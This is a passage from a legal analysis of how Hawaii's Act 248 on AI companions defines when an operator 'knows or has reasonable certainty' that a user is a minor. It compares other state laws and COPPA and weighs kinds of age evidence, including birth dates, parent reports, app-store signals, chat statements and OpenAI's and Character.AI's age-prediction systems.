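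The text does not require an operator to find out anyone's age. "Has" describes what the operator possesses now, and neither subsection requires it to ask for, check or estimate a user's age. In its findings, the legislature said that regulation should "proactively avoid the mandatory collection of data" such as identity documents. Colorado's April draft also supports this reading. It used Hawaii's phrase and separately required operators to estimate or obtain users' ages by commercially reasonable methods, which would have been unnecessary if reasonable certainty already included a duty to investigate.

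Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March 2026 that the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued that wording like Hawaii's could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on users' behavior. "There's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive," said Koustubh Bagchi, a vice president of the group. The Act requires neither, but the group's concern is more plausible as a prediction, because a company that can't tell where reasonable certainty begins may decide that checking everyone's age is cheaper than arguing about the standard.

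The combined reading requires the operator to draw the obvious conclusion from information it already has, but not to investigate. The Act doesn't settle whether an operator "has" everything on its servers or only what a person or a system has processed. An AI companion by definition remembers earlier sessions. If the companion asks the boy the next afternoon whether he is still grounded over the science test, the operator's system has stored that fact and used it. The operator would struggle to argue that it did not have the information, even if no employee ever saw it. The case is weaker for a remark in a year-old log that no person or program has consulted since.

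### How far Hawaii's other laws help

A court will find little guidance in decisions on other AI companion laws. In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) told Colorado's attorney general that most of these laws had not yet taken effect or gone through rulemaking or enforcement. A court could instead look to two places in Hawaii's older law.

One definition of "knowingly" is in Hawaii's criminal code, at section 702-206 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes. A person acts knowingly as to a circumstance when he is aware that it exists, and as to a result when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. A user's age is a circumstance, so under this definition an operator "knows" that a user is a minor only when it is actually aware of that fact.

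The definition is less help with "reasonable certainty". Its similar phrase, "practically certain", shows that Hawaii law sometimes accepts less than absolute certainty as knowledge, but the code uses it for future results, which nobody can know absolutely, and still requires awareness. The Model Penal Code, the national template for Hawaii's code, adds that a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Hawaii's definition of "knowingly" lacks that rule. One could argue that "reasonable certainty" brings something like it into Act 248, although the phrase would then cover only an operator that was aware of the probability.

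The criminal code may also not be a guide to the standard at all, because Act 248 is a civil law and the legislature referred to criminal-law definitions where it wanted them. It gave "serious bodily injury" the meaning in section 707-700 of the criminal code and took "sexually explicit conduct" from federal criminal law, but it made no such reference for knowledge.

The phrase also appears in the law of damages. A business that sues for lost profits must prove them with reasonable certainty, so that juries don't award money on guesswork. In *Chung v. Kaonohi Center Company* (1980), the Hawaii Supreme Court accepted that a new business with no record of earnings could recover lost profits if it proved them to that standard. Courts in these cases tolerate some imprecision in the evidence but reject speculation, and they don't ask what the defendant believed about the profits. This is the best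 support in Hawaii law for treating reasonable certainty as a standard for evidence rather than a state of mind.

The damages rule carries over only in part. A damages court weighs all the evidence both sides have gathered, often years later, while an operator has to act during its relationship with the user, on the information it has at the time. The damages rule also largely concerns the size of a loss, which a court can approximate, whereas whether a user is under 18 is a yes-or-no question.

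A Hawaii court should not read "reasonable certainty" in Act 248 to mean only "more likely than not", which is how many courts read it when doctors testify to a reasonable degree of medical certainty. Under that reading, an operator would owe the extra duties to anyone who was slightly more likely than not to be a minor. Section 1-14 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes directs judges to understand the words of a law in their usual sense, and hardly anyone outside a courtroom would call a 51 percent chance a certainty.

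### Stricter and looser standards elsewhere

The oldest comparable rule is in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which protects children under 13. It covers operators of services directed to those children and any other operator that has "actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child". When the Federal Trade Commission issued its first rule under the act in 1999, it gave the example of an operator that learns a child's age or grade from a registration form. It also said that general-audience sites did not have to investigate their visitors' ages. An operator can therefore have actual knowledge without a birth date, but it has to learn comparable information about the child's age.

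California's companion law imposes its duties for "a user that the operator knows is a minor". Eichen and Leong take this to mean that the operator has clear and specific information about the user's age, and they put Washington in the same group. Hawaii's subsection (d) adds "or has reasonable certainty" after "knows". California's law was already in force when Hawaii's legislators took up their bill, so they could have used "knows" alone if they had wanted the same threshold.

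Nebraska uses Hawaii's phrase in its definition of a minor. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), a minor is someone who, "based upon the circumstance, the operator has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" is under 18. A fifteen-year-old whose age the operator has no way of knowing is therefore not a minor under Nebraska's law. In Hawaii she is a minor, but the practical result is the same because the operator does not yet owe her the extra duties.

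The words "based upon the circumstance" matter more because they refer to the surrounding facts, which makes it easier to argue in Nebraska that reasonable certainty depends on evidence. Hawaii's Act has no such words. An operator could argue that without them the standard depends only on belief, but that argument is weak unless Hawaii's legislators considered the words and rejected them. According to Eichen and Leong, Idaho and Iowa also use "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

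Eichen and Leong also put Colorado in this group, but it seems to have dropped the standard before its bill became law. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* had "knows or has reasonable certainty" when introduced in February and still had it in the April draft. The Senate then amended the bill in May. The official summary of the Act as signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), describes the duties as applying "if an operator knows" that a user is a minor. The summary may be abbreviated, but the draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed on 11 August to implement the Act also suggest a change. Those rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), list factors for deciding whether an operator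 "willfully disregarded clear and convincing information" about a user's age and do not mention reasonable certainty.

This limits what Hawaii can borrow from Colorado. Tobey and colleagues expect Colorado's final rules to influence courts and regulators that face similar statutory language, since no other state with a companion law has comparable guidance. But the two states' knowledge standards apparently no longer use similar language. Willful disregard implies that the operator had the information and chose to ignore it, which the moderator who never thought about age did not do. Unlike Hawaii, Colorado also requires operators to estimate users' ages, and FPF explains that the estimated age then counts as knowledge.

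Connecticut, Georgia and Oregon have constructive knowledge standards. Eichen and Leong quote two formulas from these laws, "knows or has reason to believe" and "knows or reasonably should have known". American tort law has long drawn a similar distinction between having reason to know a fact and being someone who should know it. A person has reason to know a fact if the information she already holds would lead a reasonable person to infer it. She should know it if a reasonably careful person in her position would have found it out, which can require some inquiry, at least from someone with a duty to take care.

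On this view, the combined reading of Hawaii's phrase is a demanding form of constructive knowledge. Like "reason to believe", it depends on information the operator already holds, but that information has to support near certainty, not just a belief. If a court decided that the operator's actual belief is what counts, Hawaii's standard would no longer be one of constructive knowledge and would be close to California's.

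Tobey and colleagues describe the knowledge standard in most companion laws as "knows, or has reason to know". Eichen and Leong sort ten states by their standards, and only three fit that description. A parent in Hawaii who relied on it would expect more protection than the Act provides, because an operator can have reason to believe that a user is a minor without being reasonably certain of it.

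### One account under each standard

Suppose a 13-year-old boy signs up for a companion app with an email address, and the app never asks his age. He types, "I need help with eighth-grade homework," which a parent, tutor or new teacher could also have typed. Over the next month, he mentions his eighth-grade locker, his homeroom teacher and the phone his mother takes away at 10 p.m., but no employee reads any of his messages.

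| Standard | After the first request | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge (California, Washington) | No extra duties | None, unless the operator has in fact identified him as a minor |
| Reasonable certainty, if belief counts | No extra duties | None, unless the operator was in fact sure |
| Reasonable certainty, if evidence counts | No extra duties | Extra duties, probably |
| Reasonable certainty, if probability alone counts | Probably no extra duties | Extra duties if the probability is high enough, but the Act gives no figure |
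| Constructive knowledge (Connecticut, Georgia, Oregon) | Arguable | Extra duties |

The first request gives an operator some reason to believe that a minor is typing, so under a "reason to believe" standard, the state could argue that the standard was met from the first evening. But a parent or tutor could also have sent the request, so it should not be enough under any reading of Hawaii's "knows or has reasonable certainty" standard.

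After a month, most explanations in which the user is an adult no longer fit. A tutor, for example, wouldn't have an eighth-grade locker. An operator in Hawaii could still argue that the user might be an adult writing fiction or playing a part, but "reasonable" certainty doesn't require it to rule out every far-fetched possibility. Colorado's draft rules similarly count "recurring discussion of grade-level and high-school situations" among the signals an operator should act on, and the word "recurring" suggests that one mention would not be enough.

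Outcomes in states that require actual knowledge are harder to predict than the table implies. If the companion has stored a note that the user is in eighth grade, a prosecutor in California could argue that the operator has learned the user's grade just as it would from a registration form. The operator would reply that it asks for information on a form so that it can act on the answer, while the note is one of thousands that no one has looked at. In Hawaii, the state could concede that nobody knew and still argue that the operator was reasonably certain, as long as the court judged certainty by the evidence.

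The federal children's privacy law would not protect this boy, because it covers only children under thirteen and eighth-graders are usually thirteen or fourteen. If he were in fourth grade, the operator's actual knowledge would matter under that law too.

### Where the wording came from

Hawaii's phrase, or a close variant, appeared in bills in several states within a few months. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by 18 March, but certain bills overlap well beyond the repetition expected from that number. The Nebraska Legislature's *LB1185* (2026), a January bill, used "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Colorado's February bill used "knows or has reasonable certainty". In March, Transformer quoted the "actual knowledge" version from Hawaii's bill.

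Nebraska's enacted law and Act 248 also use nearly the same words for the ban on unpredictable rewards, the choice between a persistent disclaimer and repeated notices, and the limits on sexual statements. LB1185 defined an operator as someone who "develops and makes available" the service, the wording Hawaii's conference committee settled on in April. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have written all this independently.

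Transformer identified six similar bills, in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. It listed when the rules on minors apply as one of three main differences between those bills and a law that Oregon passed in March. The six did not all use the same condition. Arizona's bill referred simply to "an account holder who is a minor", and Georgia's final law has a constructive knowledge standard. Iowa, which was not among the six, enacted a law with Hawaii's phrase.

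The bills also took different routes. Transformer expected Nebraska's to die in committee, but legislators moved parts of it into LB 525, which also regulates the sale of farm data, and the governor approved that bill on 14 April (LegiScan, *NE LB525*, 2026). The law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Idaho's act as closely following Nebraska's model. The acts are similar, but Idaho passed its act in early April, before Nebraska's became law, so the note doesn't establish who copied whom.

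Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, according to Transformer. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role in writing them. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the industry was following a familiar "playbook" in which lobbyists supply the full text of bills. Bagchi said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when working with legislators on individual provisions.

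Google asked Hawaii to require a notice every three hours, as Nebraska's law does. It could have been defending its own template, or it could have only wanted the same rule everywhere. The legislature ultimately returned to an hourly notice, so it did not enact everything Google asked for.

None of this shows who first wrote "reasonable certainty" or what they meant by it. The phrase may have been a compromise between actual and constructive knowledge, or it may have been meant to reassure operators that suspicion alone would not be enough. Even a memo from the drafter explaining the phrase would carry limited weight in court unless Hawaii's legislators had seen it, because a judge interpreting Act 248 has to decide what the legislators enacted.

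## What evidence of age could meet the standard

Act 248 does not list what evidence establishes a user's age, so an operator has to weigh whatever information it holds. On the most defensible reading of the standard, the operator has reasonable certainty once that information leaves no serious doubt that the user is under 18. A birth date is usually the strongest evidence and writing style the weakest, but the details of a case can reverse that order.

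In testimony to a House committee on 1 April, Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the nonprofit Transparency Coalition, proposed defining "knows" to include all information and inferences about age known to the operator. His definition listed the age a user gives for her account, an age she states in any chat the operator has a right to access, and any age the operator assigns to her, even for marketing. The Act contains none of this. The omission doesn't show that the legislature meant to exclude such evidence, though an operator could argue that it does. The definition would have made each item count as knowledge automatically. Without it, a court still has to decide how convincing each item is.

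### Birth dates and parents' reports

If a girl gives a birth date that makes her fifteen, the operator knows she is a minor on any reading of the Act. People do lie about their age online, but a fifteen-year-old who claims to be 22 gains access, while an adult gains almost nothing by claiming to be fifteen, so the operator can hardly dismiss the date as a possible lie. The operator can also use it to work out when she will turn 18 and its extra duties to her will end.

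An adult birth date proves much less, because an app that admits only adults gives every child who wants to use it a reason to type a false year. The date is still some evidence, since most people who enter an adult date are adults. If the account contains nothing else, the operator has no reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. But the date should not outweigh specific evidence that the user is a child.

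An operator may hold an age for a user that its staff never see. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a Georgetown report on Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI, asked whether those platforms' practices already met the "willful disregard" standard in Colorado's privacy law. It treated age data in a platform's network traffic as separate evidence from the age a user declares at sign-up. A companion app may likewise include an age for the user in the data it sends.

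A parent's report can be almost as strong as a birth date. A mother in Hilo might write to the operator, identify her daughter's account, and explain that the girl is thirteen and lied about her birth year. The mother is in a position to know, and her message explains the adult date on file. Once an employee reads the message and believes it, the operator knows the girl is a minor. If no one reads it, the state needs a court to judge certainty by the evidence the operator had rather than by what its employees believed.

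The operator may reasonably worry about false reports. A former boyfriend could pose as the father of a 25-year-old woman to get her account restricted. A report that matches the account's email address or payment details therefore deserves more weight than one that only names the account. A link between a parent's account and a child's is stronger evidence still. ChatGPT offers such links. If a companion app did the same and the girl accepted her mother's invitation, both of them would have told the operator that she was a child.

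### Age signals from app stores

From January 2027, California will require operating systems and app stores to pass age information to apps. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend that law, parents will be able to set a phone or computer used mainly by their child to send the child's age bracket without identifying the child. The brackets are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over.

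California's *AB 1043*, the 2025 act that created the system, requires developers to request the signal when a user downloads and launches their app. The act deems a developer that receives the signal to have "actual knowledge" of the user's age range. According to a CalMatters bill digest, that knowledge extends to every platform on which the app runs, even if the developer willfully disregards the signal. If a companion app's developer receives the 13-to-15 bracket from a girl's phone, the developer would therefore be deemed to know her age range when she continues the conversation on a laptop.

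Under one version of the amending bill, AB 1856, the deemed knowledge would apply only to the device that sent the signal. *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (Alajaji, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that in July legislators dropped their plan to extend the system to browsers and websites. The rest of the bill was still moving through the legislature at that time.

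Texas and Utah require more of app stores than California does. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide to the California act by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that Texas requires a "commercially reasonable method of verification", while California relies on the age someone enters for the device. The guide gave effective dates of 1 January 2026 for Texas and 6 May 2026 for Utah. Opponents challenged the Texas law, but a federal appeals court allowed the state to enforce it during the litigation. *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court left that decision in place on 28 May. The Texas law also requires stores to seek a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, so a signal from Texas may reflect both an age check and a parent's decision.

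Hawaii has no age-signal law. When Eichen and Leong compared the state chatbot laws in July, California was the only state with both an age-signal law and a chatbot law that depends on age. They also write that a developer will be considered to have actual knowledge once an app store has passed on a user's age. California's statute provides for this, but Act 248 has no equivalent rule.

An age signal sent under California's law could still matter in Hawaii. Suppose a family moves from San Diego to Honolulu after the daughter's companion app has received a signal placing her in the 13-to-15 bracket. California's law does not control what "knows" means in a Hawaii statute, but the operator still has a specific statement, probably from a parent, that she was under 16. Unless something in the account casts doubt on the signal, the operator has reasonable certainty. If its system has already used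 the signal to give her a minor's settings, the state can plausibly claim actual knowledge too.

If an operator received the signal and ignored it, California would still deem it to know the user's age. In Hawaii, the outcome would depend on whether "reasonable certainty" refers to the evidence the operator had or to what it actually believed, the same question raised by the mother's unread message.

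According to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1043, the state's privacy act restricts the sale of children's data only when a business has actual knowledge of their age, and an age signal under AB 1043 could provide that knowledge. Kelley Drye says that AB 1043 does not specify how a developer should respond to the age it receives, and that its protections add to those in other laws. The interaction between the two statutes is a useful parallel for Hawaii, but not a precedent, because both are Californian.

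A signal's main weakness is that it describes a device's usual user. A father may borrow his daughter's tablet, or a girl may use her mother's phone, which sends the adult bracket. If the app asks each person to open an account, the operator can weigh the signal against that account's history. An adult signal from the mother's phone should count for little if the user keeps saying she has to give the phone back to her mother.

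### Statements in chat and school accounts

What a user says in conversation can be better evidence of her age than the birth date she entered. She may have given a false date to get past a sign-up screen, but she usually has no such reason to lie to a companion about her school day.

A girl might register with a birth date that makes her 24, then ask her companion what to wear to the middle-school dance, complain that her best friend has a different lunch period, and sign off because her mother wants the phone. The birth date and the conversation can't both be accurate. The operator can easily explain a false birth date but has no good explanation for an adult saying these things, so it has reasonable certainty that she is a minor. If she had only asked about the dance, the operator would not have had reasonable certainty and could have relied on the birth date to treat her as an adult.

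A direct statement such as "I'm 13" is harder to judge. If the account has no birth date, the statement should normally be enough, because few adults would say it about themselves. But users often role-play on companion apps, so an adult may be speaking as a character. "I'm 13 and I've just found a dragon's egg" is weak evidence because it sounds like part of a story, while "I have to stop, I'm 13 and my mom checks my phone" is much stronger because it interrupts the story. If the account lists an adult birth date, a single serious statement may or may not be enough. If the user repeats it, or other details support it, the birth date no longer casts serious doubt on it.

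In the Common Sense Media Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers used accounts registered to adults and told ChatGPT that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged the statement, but none of the accounts switched to the version for teenagers in repeated testing over many days. ChatGPT is probably not an AI companion under Act 248, so the test does not show a violation. If an AI companion acknowledged a child's age in this way, its operator would have to argue that the statement was unconvincing or that a reply from its software is not a belief held by the company.

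A school email address alone does not give the operator knowledge or reasonable certainty that a user is a minor, because teachers, office staff and college students also have school addresses, and most college students are adults. If the school's sign-in system also identifies the user as a seventh-grade student, the operator has a record from an institution that knows the user's approximate age, and only strong contrary evidence should outweigh that record. A twelfth-grade record is less conclusive because many students turn 18 before they graduate.

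### How OpenAI predicts age

A company can also estimate age from how people use its product. OpenAI began rolling out such a system for ChatGPT in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that combines the user's stated age with how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and usage patterns over time. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

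The model uses these signals to estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. If so, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult birth date at signup. The estimate can change, so an account may move to the teenage version after months in the adult one. The user then receives an email and a prompt to verify her age through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the protections and stops predicting her age.

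OpenAI says that it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident of a user's age or has incomplete information, so an account's placement in the teenage version does not prove that the company is reasonably certain of the user's age. An operator of an AI companion with the same policy could truthfully tell a Hawaii court that it had protected some users because it was unsure of their age. The underlying score would be better evidence than the placement, since it might show that the system rated one user as almost certainly a minor and another as borderline.

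OpenAI calls the system "not perfect" on its help page but gives no error rate there or in its January announcement. The best available figure comes from Wall Street Journal reporting, summarized by The Decoder and Sherwood News in March 2026, that the system had classified minors as adults in about 12 percent of cases. The Decoder put the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million. If the rate held for all of them, the system would have classified about 12 million minors as adults.

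That figure covers only one of the two possible errors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults also ended up in the teenage version during the rollout, but user complaints do not provide an error rate. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can calculate how likely a flagged account is to belong to a minor.

In August, OpenAI repackaged the protections as ChatGPT for Teens and applied them to every under-18 user it could detect (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In a later test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, plainly stating an age was not enough to move the test accounts into the teen version. The test does not establish how often the system misses real teenagers, because the accounts may have lacked the months of after-school use that the model uses as a sign of age.

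The US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluates software that estimates age from photographs of faces, and its results could help a court assess a selfie check. Those results do not show how accurately a model infers age from bedtimes and conversation topics.

### From a score to reasonable certainty

Both error rates matter, as a hypothetical example shows. An operator has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 percent of them held by minors. Its age-estimation system can run at a loose setting, which flags 90 percent of minors and 5 percent of adults, or at a strict setting, which flags 60 percent of minors and 0.5 percent of adults.

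| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged, out of 100,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Adults flagged, out of 900,000 | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Minors' share of flagged accounts | 67% | 93% |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The loose setting flags most of the minors, but a third of the accounts it flags belong to adults. The strict setting lowers that share to 7 percent but misses 40,000 minors.

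Minors' share of the flagged accounts is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of all accounts that minors hold, *s* is the proportion of minors the system flags, and *f* is the proportion of adults it flags. This share depends heavily on *p*. If minors held only 2 percent of the accounts, the strict setting would flag 12,000 minors and 4,900 adults, and minors' share of the flagged accounts would fall from 93 to 71 percent. The same software can therefore justify more confidence that a flagged user is a minor on an app whose cartoon characters attract many children than on one used mostly by retirees.

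A claim about overall accuracy can mislead for the same reason. Colorado's 2025 social media bill called for methods at least 95 percent accurate. On the invented app with 100,000 minors, a system that correctly classified 95 percent of minors and 95 percent of adults would flag 95,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so only 68 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to minors.

Act 248 names no percentage, so no figure in the table automatically meets or fails the standard. If 67 percent of flagged users are minors, one in three is an adult, and the flag alone should not count as reasonable certainty. At 93 percent, the state has a good argument that the flag is enough, though the operator can respond that one flagged user in fourteen is an adult. The 93 percent is also an average across flagged accounts. An account that barely reached the cutoff may be much less likely to belong to a minor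 than one with an extreme score, so a court should consider the individual account.

A weak flag can become convincing when other evidence supports it. At the loose setting, the odds that a flagged user is a minor are two to one. If the user also makes a remark that minors make ten times as often as adults, the odds rise to twenty to one, a probability of about 95 percent. This calculation works only if the remark is new information. If the system already uses conversation topics, its score may already reflect a remark about school, for example, and the operator or the state would then be counting that remark twice.

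Contrary evidence works in the same way. If a flagged user later passes a reliable identity check, there is no longer a basis for certainty that she is a minor. An adult birth date is much weaker evidence, especially if the system already took it into account. The absence of a flag does not prove that a user is an adult. At the strict setting, about 4 percent of unflagged accounts belong to minors. A user who has given a birth date that makes her fifteen is a known minor even if the system does not flag her.

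Writing style is the weakest evidence an operator is likely to hold. Slang, spelling mistakes and emoji may be more common among teenagers, but plenty of adults write that way, and a careful fourteen-year-old may not. Style alone gives neither knowledge nor reasonable certainty, and if the user has entered an adult birth date, even an unchecked one leaves serious doubt that they are a minor. Style can still contribute to an age estimate that draws on many signals. A mention of seventh-grade homework is stronger evidence, even in the same misspelled message, because it is a fact about the user's life.

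### How Character.AI sorted its accounts

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, has combined several of these kinds of evidence. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 and introduce a system to group users by age (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Its model inferred age from the characters a user chose and other data from the site and third parties, according to a summary of The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. A user wrongly flagged as a minor could take a selfie, and Persona would ask for an identity document only if the selfie check failed, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025).

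How well this worked is disputed. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged in a January lawsuit that the restriction on chats applied only to users who reported that they were under 18. If so, the company still relied on declared ages after announcing a system to estimate users' ages.

Character.AI also had to sort its accounts for its bankruptcy sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company had more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the proposed sale terms or at least exclude children's conversations. On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to the winning bidder, Smirks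 and Pangs Acquisition. The sale still needs approval from the court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

To keep that promise, Character.AI has to decide which accounts belong to minors. If it withholds a Hawaii user's account because she registered as a fifteen-year-old, it cannot credibly claim under Act 248 that it lacked reasonable certainty about her age. If it withholds the account only because its model flagged her as a possible minor, the decision may reflect caution rather than reasonable certainty, as it does at OpenAI. It is unclear from the announcement whether "under-18 users" means only those who registered as minors or also those the model flagged.

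If a fifteen-year-old gave an adult birth date and the model did not identify her as a minor, her account would transfer to the buyer along with the adults' accounts. Her chat history would also transfer, because the company is transferring user information to let people continue their conversations. If the buyer then runs the service as an operator under the Act, it will have, from its first day, everything she has told her companion about school.

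## Whether the standard rewards operators for not knowing

At the House Judiciary Committee's hearing on 1 April 2026, two advocacy groups argued that the bill gave operators a reason not to find out who was a child. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition submitted almost identical wording. An operator that never asks users their age and ignores contextual signals, they wrote, "could plausibly claim" that it was never reasonably certain that any user was a minor. Tobin had raised the same objection at two House hearings in March, where he called the word "certainty" "too definitive". The argument runs as follows:

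1. An operator owes the extra duties only if it knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is a minor.
2. The law does not require the operator to find out.
3. Carrying out the duties costs the operator money or engagement.
4. So an operator does better if it never asks users their age and ignores signs that they are minors.

The Act's text supports the premises about knowledge and inquiry. The premise about cost is true of some duties but hardly true of others. The conclusion does not distinguish between two kinds of conduct that the Act may treat quite differently.

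### What it costs to know

A permanent label telling a girl that her companion is software costs almost nothing. Giving up manipulative goodbyes could cost a great deal, because De Freitas and colleagues found that they keep users in the conversation. Jaisimha, who has worked at Microsoft and Amazon, told the committee that potential legal liability strongly influences whether companies make expensive safety changes. He was arguing for private lawsuits, which the Act does not allow, but his point also supports the premise that companies consider the cost of safety measures before adopting them.

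The first Senate draft limited advertising and profiling only for known minors, which would have given operators a financial reason not to learn users' ages. Each time a user honestly entered a birth date that made them under 18, the operator would have lost that account from its advertising business. The second Senate draft removed this incentive by extending the limits to every user. The Act contains neither version. An operator therefore loses less by knowing that a user is a minor than it would have under the first Senate draft, but only because the Act protects known minors less.

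### Ignoring evidence and never collecting it

Suppose an app asks only for an email address. A girl in Kailua tells her AI companion about her sixth-grade teacher and her plans for a birthday party, and the companion later wishes her a happy twelfth birthday. On the most defensible reading, "reasonable certainty" depends on the evidence an operator holds, so this operator has reasonable certainty that she is a minor and gains nothing by ignoring the evidence. If the phrase instead requires actual belief, the operator can say that nobody at the company believed anything about her, and the standard does reward operators for not knowing.

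The objection was stronger against the bill as it stood on 1 April than it is against the Act. The bill then covered any public service that mainly simulated conversation, including chatbots that forget each session when it ends. The Act covers only AI companions, which by definition remember their users and talk with them about personal matters. For a child, those matters are largely school, parents and friends, so if a twelve-year-old talks to a companion a lot, its operator will almost certainly store evidence of the child's age before long.

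An operator that never asks users' ages can more easily avoid knowing that a user is a minor when the user is an older teenager. A seventeen-year-old who talks about her job, her car and a breakup may sound like a nineteen-year-old, and a month of conversation may leave real doubt about her age. A birth date or a good age estimate might settle the matter, but the Act requires neither. Briana Harmon told the committee that a company that chooses not to estimate age "can claim it never knew". That claim would probably succeed for a user like this seventeen-year-old, because the company would not have known her age.

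### When courts treat ignorance as knowledge

American courts do not always accept ignorance as a defense when a defendant has arranged it. In the patent case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a jury could find willful blindness, which counts as knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

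An operator could meet both conditions. Suppose its engineers notice that the companion's memory keeps storing notes such as "is in seventh grade", and a manager tells them to block all notes about school or age. The manager realizes that the users behind those notes are probably children and has acted to keep the company from finding out, much as the fryer company did. An operator that never built an age-estimation system has taken no comparable action, so the doctrine would probably not apply to it.

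The belief must also be about a particular user, because the Act's duties depend on whether "a user" is a minor. A manager may know that a third of the app's users are minors without thinking that any particular user is probably one, and this general knowledge does not trigger the duties.

*Global-Tech* interprets federal patent law, and a Hawaii court need not follow it. An operator would add that legislatures know how to write deliberate ignorance into a statute. Colorado's privacy law applies to services that "willfully disregard" that a user is a minor, and *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* notes that the term appears in similar state and federal legislation, but Hawaii's legislature did not use it. The state could reply that "knows" already covers willful blindness, because courts treat it as a form of knowledge. That is the better argument, although the operator has some support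 from Hawaii's criminal code, whose definition of "knowingly" lacks the Model Penal Code's rule on high probability.

The doctrine matters most if a court decides that "reasonable certainty" requires actual belief. The state could still use it against the manager who blocked the notes, but probably not against an operator whose staff had never looked at the memory.

### Reasons to estimate age anyway

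Operators have reasons besides Hawaii's law to learn their users' ages. NetChoice told a House committee that targeted advertising is the economic foundation of countless free digital services, and advertisers often want to know how old their audience is. A companion's designers may want to know too, since a character that suits a forty-year-old will probably bore a fourteen-year-old.

Fear of lawsuits is probably a stronger motive. The Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that works against sexual exploitation, described two cases in its testimony. In one, a Florida mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's death by suicide, and her case against Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026. In the other, a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had coached a teenager on methods of self-harm before his death, and parental controls followed. Act 248 leaves an operator's duties under other laws in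 place, so an operator that avoids learning users' ages to escape the Act may have to explain that choice to a jury in another case.

Tobin linked to OpenAI's announcement of its age-prediction system as evidence that companies can already estimate age. The announcement is good evidence of that, but it also weakens his argument a little because OpenAI made it months before Act 248 became law. Georgetown's study likewise concluded that platforms have access to methods that help them determine whether some users are minors. That doesn't mean platforms use those methods, and the study did not assess whether companies followed their stated policies.

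These motives are weakest at some of the companies the Act most clearly covers. OpenAI is large and closely watched, but ChatGPT is probably not an AI companion under the Act. A small companion-app company that relies on subscriptions has no advertisers asking about its users' ages, and it has less to fear from a lawsuit if it has few assets. Character.AI is a closer comparison than OpenAI, but it announced its age-estimation system only as lawsuits were mounting. From January 2027, developers covered by California's age-signal law will have to request age signals there, but an operator that serves only users elsewhere can still choose not to ask.

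### What happened under federal children's privacy law

Companies have worked under a similar rule since 2000, when the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, took effect. Under guidance on the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, services for general audiences do not have to investigate their users' ages. But if a service asks for or otherwise collects information establishing that a visitor is under 13, it must comply with the law, which generally means getting a parent's consent. Asking users' ages therefore creates a risk that a service can avoid by not asking.

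In 2014, Yelp paid $450,000 to settle FTC charges that its app had accepted registrations from children who entered birth dates showing they were under 13. If the app had never asked for birth dates, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. *Getting Children's Privacy Right Requires Opening Your Eyes*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, describes the actual knowledge standard as a loophole for companies that claim not to know their audience's age.

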